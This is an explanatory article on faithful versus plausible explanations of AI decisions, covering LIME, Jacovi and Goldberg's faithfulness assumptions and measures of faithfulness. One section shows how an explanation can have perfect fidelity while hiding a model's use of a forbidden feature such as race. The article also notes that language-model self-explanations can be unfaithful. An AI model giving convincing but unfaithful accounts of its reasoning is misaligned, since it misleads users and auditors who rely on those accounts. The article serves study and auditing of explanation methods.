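# Faithful explanations of AI decisions and unwarranted user trust

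## What explanations of AI decisions are, and why people want them

An explanation of an AI decision is any account a person receives of why a model gave a particular output. A doctor whose software suggests that a patient has the flu may also see a short list of the symptoms that counted for and against that diagnosis. A loan officer may see the main factors behind a credit score. The field that designs and tests such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The subject is difficult largely because nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

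### Why a trained model's decision is hard to inspect

A conventional program follows rules that one programmer wrote and another can read. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has a large collection of numbers, called weights, instead of such rules. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs on example data are right. To produce an output, the network puts the input through many layers of multiplication and addition using these weights. Anyone with the weights can repeat the arithmetic, but a large language model may have hundreds of billions of them, and no single weight corresponds to a reason. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, contrasts neural networks with decision trees, in which every node is a rule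 that a person can read.

Searching inside a network for familiar concepts has limited value for explaining its decisions, because finding a piece of information there does not show that it affected a decision. Language models, for example, encode grammatical features such as tense and number even when the task does not depend on them. An auditor might recover an applicant's sex from the internal numbers of a credit model and still not know whether it affected the score.

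### Kinds of explanation

One way around the problem is to use a model small enough to read directly. A decision tree for small loans might check whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, then whether their income exceeds some figure. The path an application takes through these checks explains the decision. This works only while the tree stays small, and only for a reader who can judge the rules. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) points out that a layperson shown a simple tree for a specialist task cannot tell whether its rules are good.

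If a model is too large to read, a simpler model can imitate it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of this kind, which explains one decision at a time. For example, a classifier might sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its label for one message, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to the classifier's outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula is meant to match the classifier as closely as possible on those similar copies while staying short enough to understand.

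One such classifier correctly labelled 94% of the messages held out from training, but the words it relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

A heat map scores each part of the input by its importance to the output, and usually shows the scores as colours. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed members of the public images of skin lesions, each with a model's melanoma score and a map of the pixels that had most influenced that score. A highlight is cruder, because it only marks some words of the input as the ones that mattered. In a film review that a model has labelled positive, it might mark "awesome" and "great". These kinds overlap, since colouring words by their LIME weights produces a heat map.

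Language models have added two kinds of explanation that need no separate tool. A self-explanation is a language model's account, in ordinary language, of its own answer. For example, a model asked why it labelled the film review positive may write that the reviewer praises the acting and forgives the slow start. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. For 17 times 24, it might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then give 408. Text written before the answer can influence it, unlike text written afterwards.

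*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) treats both as self-explanations and judges them "highly plausible, questionably faithful". One reason given is that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to information about how it produced the answer. LIME at least runs experiments on the classifier, whereas a self-explanation is another output, which may itself need explaining.

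### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that either can exist without the other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If people were asked which features they would use to make the same decision, and their answer was presented as the explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model.

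Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They leave the details open, but suppose the explanation lists earlier convictions and missed court dates, while the model really relied on the defendant's postcode. A judge with no explanation might have asked what the prediction was based on, and a judge with a bizarre one might have set the prediction aside. The convincing but inaccurate explanation gives the judge no reason to do either, and the defendant bears the consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is both convincing and inaccurate may be the worst case. The scenario is plausible, since Lyu and colleagues cite work on reoffending, college admission and credit in which an unfaithful explanation could hide a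 model's use of race or gender.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell whether an explanation is wrong just by reading it. Suppose an explanation of the film-review model gives most importance to "the" and "a". The model may really depend on those words, through some accident of its training data, in which case the explanation has exposed a fault in the model. Or the model may depend on "awesome", as it should, and the explanation is wrong. The reader sees the same explanation in both cases, so a reader who rejects it as silly may be rejecting an accurate account.

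Some methods favour plausibility by design. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations. Such a generator learns what a good explanation sounds like without necessarily learning what the model did.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics* (Harrington, Morley and colleagues, 1985), a volume on mathematical logic. Logicians call one theory interpretable in another if a translation turns all its theorems into theorems of the other, and faithfully interpretable if the translation turns nothing else into theorems. This has little to do with explaining a model to a person, so probably only the phrase was borrowed. Ribeiro and colleagues did more to establish the present sense of "faithful". They held that only a complete description of a model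 can be completely faithful, and asked instead that an explanation be "locally faithful", meaning that it matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question.

Herman (2017) used other terms in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, a short position paper that Jacovi and Goldberg's reference list marks as withdrawn. "Descriptive" explanations match the model as closely as their format allows, while "persuasive" ones give up some accuracy to suit the user. Herman also saw a danger in asking people to grade explanations. Because people prefer explanations that fit their expectations, and researchers copy the methods that score well, the field could drift towards persuasion without anyone choosing it.

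A footnote in Jacovi and Goldberg lists other terms that earlier papers had used to mean roughly the same thing as faithfulness, including "trustworthy", "fidelity" and "transparency". The first two can now cause confusion. "Trustworthy" more often describes a model than an explanation. "Fidelity" is most useful as a narrow measure of how often an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a small decision tree imitating a neural network, gives the same output as the model.

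### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary of trust comes largely from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. The standard review, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), begins with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

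Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system does or recommends. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator who trusts a system may have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may have to use a system they distrust.

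Experimenters have not always distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers measured trust by counting how often participants followed the machine's prediction. Explanations increased how often they did. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire. Explanations made no difference to the answers. The two results need not conflict, because the first concerns what people did and the second what they felt. Evaluating a claim that explanations raise or lower trust therefore requires checking what the experimenters measured.

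Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi and Miller call a model trustworthy in some respect if it is capable of behaving as required in that respect, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. People can trust an untrustworthy model and distrust a trustworthy one. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, and call it over-trust when it exceeds them.

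Over-trust is hard to observe directly, so most experiments look for over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish this from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. They explain that counting how often people agree with a system is not enough, because someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system will score well without telling good advice from bad. They searched the literature since 2018 and found only 22 studies that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people relied on AI appropriately.

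### The promise

Papers on explainable AI commonly give trust as a reason for the work, often as though more trust were always better. Ventura and colleagues argue that trust should match a model's capability, and that more of it is not desirable in itself. Jacovi and Miller likewise say that an explanation should increase trust in a model that deserves it and distrust in one that does not, and that either change should result from what the model can actually do.

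In an early and much simplified demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and 10 of the students trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw which parts of each image the classifier relied on, only 3 trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

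The numbers are striking, but the design is biased in favor of the explanations. The same students answered twice, and no comparison group answered a second time without seeing explanations. The experiment also included no good classifier, so explanations that made people distrust any classifier would have done just as well.

Another of their experiments partly answers this objection because it required people to choose between classifiers. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations from the newsgroup classifier described above with explanations from a version trained on data with many of the misleading words removed. The original scored higher on the newsgroup test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a separate set of religious web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Most of the workers picked the version that did better on the web pages, whereas the newsgroup test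 scores alone would have led them to pick the original.

In both experiments, anyone could recognise the fault once they saw it. Everyone knows, for example, that snow is not part of a wolf. The judge and a patient looking at a coloured map of a mole don't have that advantage. Whether explanations can give people like these the right amount of trust depends on three questions: what makes an explanation faithful, whether a faithful explanation is also true and useful, and whether it leads people to trust the model as much as they should.

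## How Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness

To test whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher has to know what counts as a model's way of reaching an output, and when two such ways are the same. In their 2020 opinion piece, Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers had not agreed on either question. Researchers had each devised tests for the properties they thought a good explanation should have, and the tests were often inconsistent with one another. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions about models that underlie these tests, and drew from each one or two corollaries about when an explanation is faithful or unfaithful.

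The assumptions therefore describe other people's practice. Jacovi and Goldberg left whether the assumptions are sound to later work, and wrote that they "do not necessarily endorse" the linearity assumption. Their own definition of faithfulness is informal. They use "reasoning" to mean only the process that leads from a model's input to its output.

### The model assumption

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if their reasoning is the same. It has two corollaries:

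- Corollary 1.1: a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions.
- Corollary 1.2: an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains.

Suppose a bank has two credit models, A and B, that approve and refuse exactly the same applicants. An explanation method attributes A's refusals to low income and B's to postcode. Under the model assumption, A and B must reason the same way because they make the same decisions. At least one of the explanations must therefore be wrong, and the method is unfaithful by Corollary 1.1.

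Corollary 1.2 applies most directly to explanations that can make decisions themselves. If a small decision tree imitates model A but makes a different decision for 8 applicants in 100, its fidelity is 92%, and on a strict reading it is unfaithful. For explanations that cannot make decisions, researchers can ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone.

"If and only if" combines two claims. Corollary 1.2 depends only on the claim that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions, which is hard to dispute if the models are deterministic. Corollary 1.1 depends on the converse, that models with the same predictions have the same reasoning. Lyu and colleagues reject the converse because different sorting algorithms can produce the same output through different steps.

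Bubble sort goes along a list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until a pass makes no swaps. Selection sort swaps the smallest number in the list with the first, then does the same with the rest of the list. Given 3, 4, 2, 1, bubble sort has 3, 2, 1, 4 after its first pass, while selection sort has 1, 4, 2, 3. Both end with 1, 2, 3, 4, and their final results match on every other list too. An accurate explanation method would describe the two algorithms differently, so it would be unfaithful by Corollary 1.1.

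Trained networks can differ in this way too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some of them turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Others, with a similar structure, use a different procedure, which the researchers named Pizza.

One could defend the model assumption by arguing that such differences disappear in a less detailed description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the clock and pizza networks, despite their low-level differences, carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. But one can keep removing detail. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe bubble sort in less and less detail until all that remains is that an unsorted list goes in and a sorted one comes out. At that level, any two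 models with the same outputs have the same reasoning, so the model assumption is true by definition and an explanation does not show how the model works.

In practice, Corollary 1.1 is even less reliable than the sorting example suggests, because researchers can usually compare two models on only a limited set of inputs. Model A might use income and model B postcode, yet the two could agree on every applicant in the bank's files because low incomes and certain postcodes go together there. A method that revealed this difference would give the bank the information it needed.

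A method can also satisfy Corollary 1.1 by never examining the model's internals. LIME, for example, uses only a model's outputs, so it treats models with identical behaviour the same way, whatever happens inside them. Its developers presented this as an advantage. Geiger and colleagues reply that, for the same reason, LIME reveals nothing meaningful about the causal steps between input and output.

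Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness that the model assumption conflates. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps. Corollary 1.2 tests only for behavioural faithfulness. Failing that test counts against an explanation, but a decision tree with 100% fidelity may still reach every decision through different steps from the model's.

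### The prediction assumption

The prediction assumption states that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. By Corollary 2, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.

For example, suppose a model labels "The acting is great" and "The acting is superb" as positive, with almost the same confidence. The explanation for the first sentence highlights "great", and the explanation for the second highlights "The". The inputs and outputs are similar but the explanations differ, so by Corollary 2 the method that produced them is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One such pair is enough to show that a method is unfaithful, but showing that no such pair exists could require checking every possible input.

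The flaw resembles the one in the model assumption. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model could label both "cat" with similar confidence while relying on body shape in one and ear shape in the other. An explanation method that accurately reported this difference would fail the test.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that this can happen with text. They needed a model whose reasons they could observe without an explanation method, so they built one in two parts. An extractor picks about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and a classifier labels the sentence from those words alone. The researchers replaced a few words in each sentence with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the extractor's choice as much as possible. When they could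 alter 10% of the words, they found a version with no overlap between the old and new choices for 31.8% of the sentences, and when they could alter 20%, they found one for 50.5%. They counted synonyms as the same word, so the substitutions do not explain the result.

The researchers searched for these worst cases, using short sentences from which the extractor picks only a few words. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model's reasons change between similar inputs in ordinary use. They do show that a model can give nearly identical sentences the same label on the basis of entirely different words. Ju and colleagues add that a shared label is weak evidence of shared reasoning, because a model with only two labels to choose from will often give the same one by chance.

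The assumption also fails in the other direction, because similar reasoning can lead to different decisions. If a lender refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000, the same rule gives opposite decisions to applicants earning £29,990 and £30,010.

### The linearity assumption

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that the contributions of different parts are independent of one another. Corollary 3 is more permissive than the other corollaries, since it is only the claim that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances.

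Researchers use the assumption to test heat maps by deletion. Suppose a heat map for a positive review gives "awesome" by far the highest score. A researcher deletes the word, and the model still classifies the review as positive with almost the same confidence. The word apparently mattered much less than the heat map indicated, so the researcher calls the heat map unfaithful. This inference requires the words to contribute independently, so that deleting "awesome" doesn't change the contributions of the others.

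The phrase "not bad" shows how the contributions of words can fail to be independent. Suppose a model's probability of "positive" is 0.50 for an empty text, 0.45 for "not", 0.10 for "bad" and 0.70 for "not bad". Adding "bad" to the empty text lowers the probability by 0.40, but adding it after "not" raises it by 0.25. If the contributions were independent, the probability for "not bad" would be 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.05. A heat map gives each word a single number, so it cannot show that the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

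A heat map of "not bad" could still be accurate if its scores meant something narrower, such as how much deleting each word alone lowers the probability. "Not" would then correctly score 0.60 and "bad" 0.25. But a reader who added the scores would expect deleting both words to lower the probability by 0.85, when it actually lowers it by 0.20.

Independence holds for some models. In a points-based credit score, each factor adds a fixed number of points regardless of the others, so a heat map of the points is exactly right. The linearity assumption is best understood as a condition that some models meet, and the cautious wording of Corollary 3 allows for that.

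### Whether the assumptions fail for language models

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that all three assumptions fail for large language models. They object to the model assumption because the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. Against the prediction assumption, they point out that changing spacing, capitals or punctuation can alter an answer, so two prompts that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. Against the linearity assumption, they argue that a language model may still detect sentiment in a text after someone has removed every word that expresses it, or answer a question when the text lacks the necessary information.

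These difficulties complicate testing, but they weaken the assumptions less than the examples of the sorting algorithms, the cats and "not bad" do. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random, so researchers can compare the probabilities or the pattern of answers over many runs. This is harder when the model writes a reasoning trace first, because two runs may reason differently, and each then needs its own explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite a finding that models with comparable performance can produce very different explanations. This has little bearing on the model assumption, because two models that are each right 90% of the time may make different errors.

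If a missing comma changes a model's answer, the prediction assumption implies that the model's reasoning changed as well, and perhaps it did. Sensitivity to punctuation is therefore not a counterexample to the assumption either, but it does show that researchers cannot rely on their own sense of which inputs are similar.

If deleting the words an explanation names doesn't change the model's answer, the result is ambiguous. The explanation may have named the wrong words, and Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that such results can be evidence of unfaithfulness. But the model may also have used those words when they were present and relied on something else when they were gone. Similarly, a person who reads in a passage that Paris is the capital of France could have answered from memory without it. Models already behaved this way before today's large ones were built. Ju and colleagues trained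 a much smaller model on multiple-choice reading exams, then deleted the questions and left only the passages and answer options. The model gave the same answer as before in 64% of cases.

The critique also applies only to self-explanations and to tests in which researchers alter the input and watch the output, not to tests that examine the inside of a network.

### Five guidelines for testing

Jacovi and Goldberg also gave five guidelines for evaluating faithfulness. One is to state which property a test measures, because many papers had confused faithfulness with plausibility. Another is to distrust claims that a model is "inherently interpretable", meaning that its design makes its reasoning visible, unless there is evidence for them. Researchers had made this claim about attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much each word draws on the others, but later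 work cast doubt on it.

The most important guideline is that measures of faithfulness should not rely on people's ratings of explanations, because those ratings measure plausibility. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can compile a set of correct explanations to compare others with.

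Ju and colleagues describe how easily plausibility, or how much sense an explanation makes to people, gets confused with faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Given the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review, one method marked "used to be" as negative and "favorite" as positive, while two rival methods did not. The method's developers cited this as evidence that it was better, because people read the phrase that way. But the model may have processed the phrase differently, just as the exam model could often answer without the question, which no person would try to do.

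Jacovi and Goldberg also bar tests of faithfulness from using correct answers, which researchers call gold labels, for a related reason. An explanation method should work just as well when the model is wrong. Suppose a model labels "Great, another two hours I'll never get back" as positive because of the word "great". A test that rewarded explanations for pointing to evidence of the correct label, negative, would favour "never get back" and penalise "great", the word the model used. Gold labels reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done, so using them shifts the test back towards measuring plausibility.

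The remaining guideline is that how well people make decisions with a system's help does not measure how faithful its explanations are. Even a heat map that misrepresents the model can be useful if it happens to look more sensible when the model is right.

Evaluations can still involve people despite the ban on human judgement. When people predict a model's output from its explanation, the researcher checks their predictions against the model and nobody rates the explanation. Lyu and colleagues warn that plausibility still affects the result, since people may predict wrongly either because the explanation is unfaithful or because they did not understand it. Researchers can also design the data so that they know the right explanation in advance. Lyu and colleagues describe studies in which researchers give reviews random labels, then change every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in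 the other. A model that does better than chance on such data must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to mention them. This gives researchers a correct explanation to compare against, but only for models trained on artificial data.

### Whether strict faithfulness is possible

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers would often find a case in which an explanation method violated one of the assumptions, then declare the method unfaithful. They considered this unproductive because they expected every method to fail such a test. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and they argued by the pigeonhole principle that the two must differ for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find.

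By the pigeonhole principle, if ten pigeons occupy nine holes, at least one hole contains more than one pigeon. In this argument, the pigeons are the courses that a model's reasoning can take, and the holes are the possible explanations. Because there are fewer explanations, some must cover more than one course of reasoning. Such an explanation leaves out whatever distinguishes the cases it covers, but it can still be true of all of them. For example, "Refused because income was below £30,000" can be true of an applicant who earns £12,000 and of one who earns £29,000, even though the numbers inside the model were different.

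Geiger and colleagues give an example of a description that omits nearly everything about a network, including all its weights, and is still exactly right. Their network receives four shapes and has to say whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both consist of matching shapes or neither does. The description is a simple algorithm that checks whether the first two shapes match, then whether the last two match, and then whether those two answers agree. The researchers set the network's weights by hand to work this way. They then verified that changing an intermediate answer in the algorithm always had the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

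The pigeonhole argument is stronger against explanations that make their own predictions. A weighted sum of six words can represent only some of the functions that a neural network can compute. If the network computes any other function, the sum must give a different output on at least one input, and the explanation is wrong there. A highlight or a sentence of text predicts nothing by itself, so the argument proves only that such an explanation is incomplete.

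Jacovi and Goldberg had other reasons to doubt that perfectly faithful explanations would be found. Many studies had found networks behaving strangely on unusual inputs, and nobody knows in advance which models or decisions correspond to concepts that people have. The later paper *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which develops a way of matching algorithms to networks, also describes a perfect match as unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. It is reasonable to predict that perfectly faithful explanations of trained networks will probably never be found, but the pigeonhole principle does not prove it.

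An explanation can do harm by being incomplete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, an analysis may identify one real pathway to an output and miss others that contribute to it. A refusal letter that names income and omits postcode could be entirely true and still leave out what the applicant most needed to know. Whether it misleads depends on what the applicant takes it to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg addressed this problem in 2021 by redefining faithfulness in terms of the causes people infer from an explanation.

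### Degrees of faithfulness

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful a method is, rather than asking whether it is faithful. They suggested measuring faithfulness for particular models and tasks, since a method might work well enough for film reviews but not for question answering. It could also be measured for regions of the input, such as a group of similar cases or even a single case. They wanted to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice", but they did not offer a formula and left that as a challenge to the field.

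Researchers who study the inside of networks now have one, called interchange intervention accuracy. The network that compares shapes shows how it works:

1. The researcher runs the network on triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the last does not, so the answer is "no".
2. The researcher runs it again on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair does not match.
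3. The researcher repeats the first run, but replaces the values of the neurons that supposedly record whether the first pair matches with their values from the second run.
4. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the network should now behave as though neither pair matched, and answer "yes".

The score is the proportion of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's call for a graded notion of faithfulness. They treat the score as one of several possible measures and say the right choice depends on the situation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate such variables inside language models, uses the score and calls it the "graded faithfulness metric". Researchers choose the model, the task and the inputs, so they can follow either route that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed.

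Even a perfect score does not show that an explanation fits a model better than its rivals do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible location for a candidate algorithm. They tested just two algorithms, which were incompatible with each other, and each scored perfectly in several places in the network. An exhaustive search is not feasible for a large model, so nobody knows how common the problem is there. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the model, which would mean giving up the idea that there is one correct account.

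Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the internal values it implies at each layer match the model's own. Researchers can apply this definition, or interchange intervention accuracy, only to explanations detailed enough to run as a program, and most explanations that users see are not.

The many numerical measures of faithfulness for heat maps and highlights conflict with one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three well-known measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model gives the made-up review "Awesome cast, great script, not dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and that one highlight marks only "awesome" while another marks only "not".

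| Highlighted word | Probability from that word alone | Probability without that word |
|---|---|---|
| "awesome" | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A measure of whether the highlighted word is enough to support the prediction favours "awesome". A measure of whether the prediction depends on the word favours "not", because deleting "not" leaves "dull" to count against the film, whereas "great" can make up for the loss of "awesome". Neither measure is faulty, but a highlight does not specify whether the word is enough to support the prediction or whether the prediction depends on it.

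Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that nobody has fully specified. An explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but this requirement does not specify what the explanation asserts, which changes to the input should count as tests of it, or how to combine the results. In their view, the answers have to come from the setting. For example, American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and under official guidance these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues applied their analysis to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing these reasons, and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices and left others open.

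The challenge from 2020 has been only partly met. Researchers can now measure faithfulness for a given model, task or even a single explanation, but they must first decide what the explanation means. None of these measures comes with a score above which an explanation is faithful enough to use. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem".

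## Why faithful, true and useful are three different things

Faithfulness is hard to measure, so evaluators may use easier checks, such as whether an explanation's statements are correct or whether people make better decisions with it. These checks measure truthfulness and utility rather than faithfulness. An explanation is truthful if its statements about the world are correct, whether or not the model relied on them. Its utility is how much it helps a person do a task, such as spotting the model's errors.

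### Cases that separate the three

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a heat map that is useful without being faithful. When the model's output is right, the map marks random content words as important, and when the output is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every label is right 80 times, but one who reverses the labels that come with marked punctuation is right all 100 times. The map is still unfaithful, because its marks are random and don't show what the model relied on.

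The map only helps users decide whether to accept an output, and a green light for right answers and a red light for wrong ones would work just as well. An engineer who tried to repair the model by changing how it handles commas would be wasting their time. No real system could produce such a map without already having the right answers, but a weaker version of the effect could arise by accident, for instance if muddled reviews cause both errors and untidy heat maps.

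An explanation can also be faithful but false. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may give a wrong answer together with an accurate account of how it got there. Suppose a model has learned from its training text the false claim that antibiotics kill the viruses that cause colds. It advises a patient with a cold to take antibiotics and gives this claim as the reason. If the claim did lead to the advice, the explanation is faithful. It is also useful to a doctor, who would see the mistake at once, but it would only make the bad advice more convincing to a patient who didn't know the claim was false.

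The opposite case is an explanation whose statements are true but describe things that did not affect the output. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, but actually bases the prediction on something like the number of days since the last appointment. Both laboratory readings could be correct, so physicians who checked them against the patient's file would be reassured and might accept a prediction they had no good reason to trust.

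In other cases the same mismatch does no harm. In another of their examples, a student asks a language model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, but a faithful report of that would teach the student nothing, whereas 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 shows how to work it out.

| Explanation | Faithful? | True about the world? | Useful? |
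|---|---|---|---|
| Random words marked when the model is right, random punctuation when it is wrong | No | Makes no claim about the world | Yes, for deciding whether to accept an output |
| "Antibiotics kill cold viruses", from a model that relied on this claim | Yes | No | To a doctor, but not to a patient who believes it |
| Correct laboratory readings, from a model that relied on appointment dates | No | Yes | No, because they hide the fault |
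| 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, from a model that had memorised the answer | No | Yes | Yes, to a student |
| A printout of all the model's weights | Yes | Makes no claim about the world | To almost nobody |

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

Fidelity might seem a safer substitute for faithfulness, since it compares an explanation's outputs with the model's own. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even perfect fidelity is not enough. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a model that uses a feature its users would forbid, such as race, and an explanation that mentions only a feature they would permit. The proof is a single example:

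1. Call the permitted feature x₁ and the forbidden feature x₂. Values of x₁ follow a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂ is always equal to x₁.
2. The model outputs 1 if x₂ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise.
3. The explanation is the rule "output 1 if x₁ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise".
4. Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the rule and the model disagree on a case drawn from the data. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal, either both are at least zero or neither is. The two never disagree, and fidelity is 1.

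Suppose x₁ is a score for an applicant's income and x₂ a score for their neighbourhood. A lender could tell every refused applicant that their income score was too low, and this explanation would match every decision the model had made. But changing the income score alone would never change the model's output.

The rule and the model disagree on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the rule gives 1 and the model gives 0. No applicant in the data has these values, so the disagreement doesn't affect the fidelity score. Lakkaraju and Bastani could have ruled out this explanation by requiring agreement on every conceivable input, but the two sorting algorithms show that even this would not guarantee faithfulness.

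Two features that always match are an extreme case, but the problem does not depend on them. The forbidden feature need only be predictable from the permitted ones, and a second theorem limits how much fidelity a misleading explanation then has to give up. Suppose the following:

- The best explanation of a model that uses race, with no restriction on what it mentions, disagrees with the model on 5% of cases.
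- A second model, built without race, disagrees with the first on 3%.
- Leaving race out of an explanation of the second model costs at most 1 percentage point of fidelity.

At worst, these disagreements add up. The unrestricted explanation disagrees with the second model on at most 8% of cases, so the best explanation that omits race disagrees with that model on at most 9% and with the first on at most 12%. An auditor who accepted any explanation with at least 85% fidelity would therefore accept one that never mentioned race. Lakkaraju and Bastani also built such explanations, which raised trust among the legal and criminal justice experts who saw them.

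### Dividing credit between two identical features

The same two features cause trouble for Shapley values, the standard way to score the importance of features in tables of data. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payout among players who cooperate. The players join one at a time, and each receives credit for the resulting change in the payout. That change can depend on who joined earlier, so a player's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order.

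To explain a model's output, researchers treat the features as players in a game. The payout for a group of features is the model's average output when only those features are known. The model still needs a value for every feature, so researchers have to fill in the missing ones. The marginal (or interventional) method draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional (or observational) method averages only over cases that match the known values.

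For an applicant whose x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the model in Theorem 3.1 outputs 1. With no features known, the average output is 0.5, because half of all cases are above zero. The difference of 0.5 is split between the two features.

| Features known | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ (permitted) only | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₂ (forbidden) only | 1 | 1 |
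| Both | 1 | 1 |

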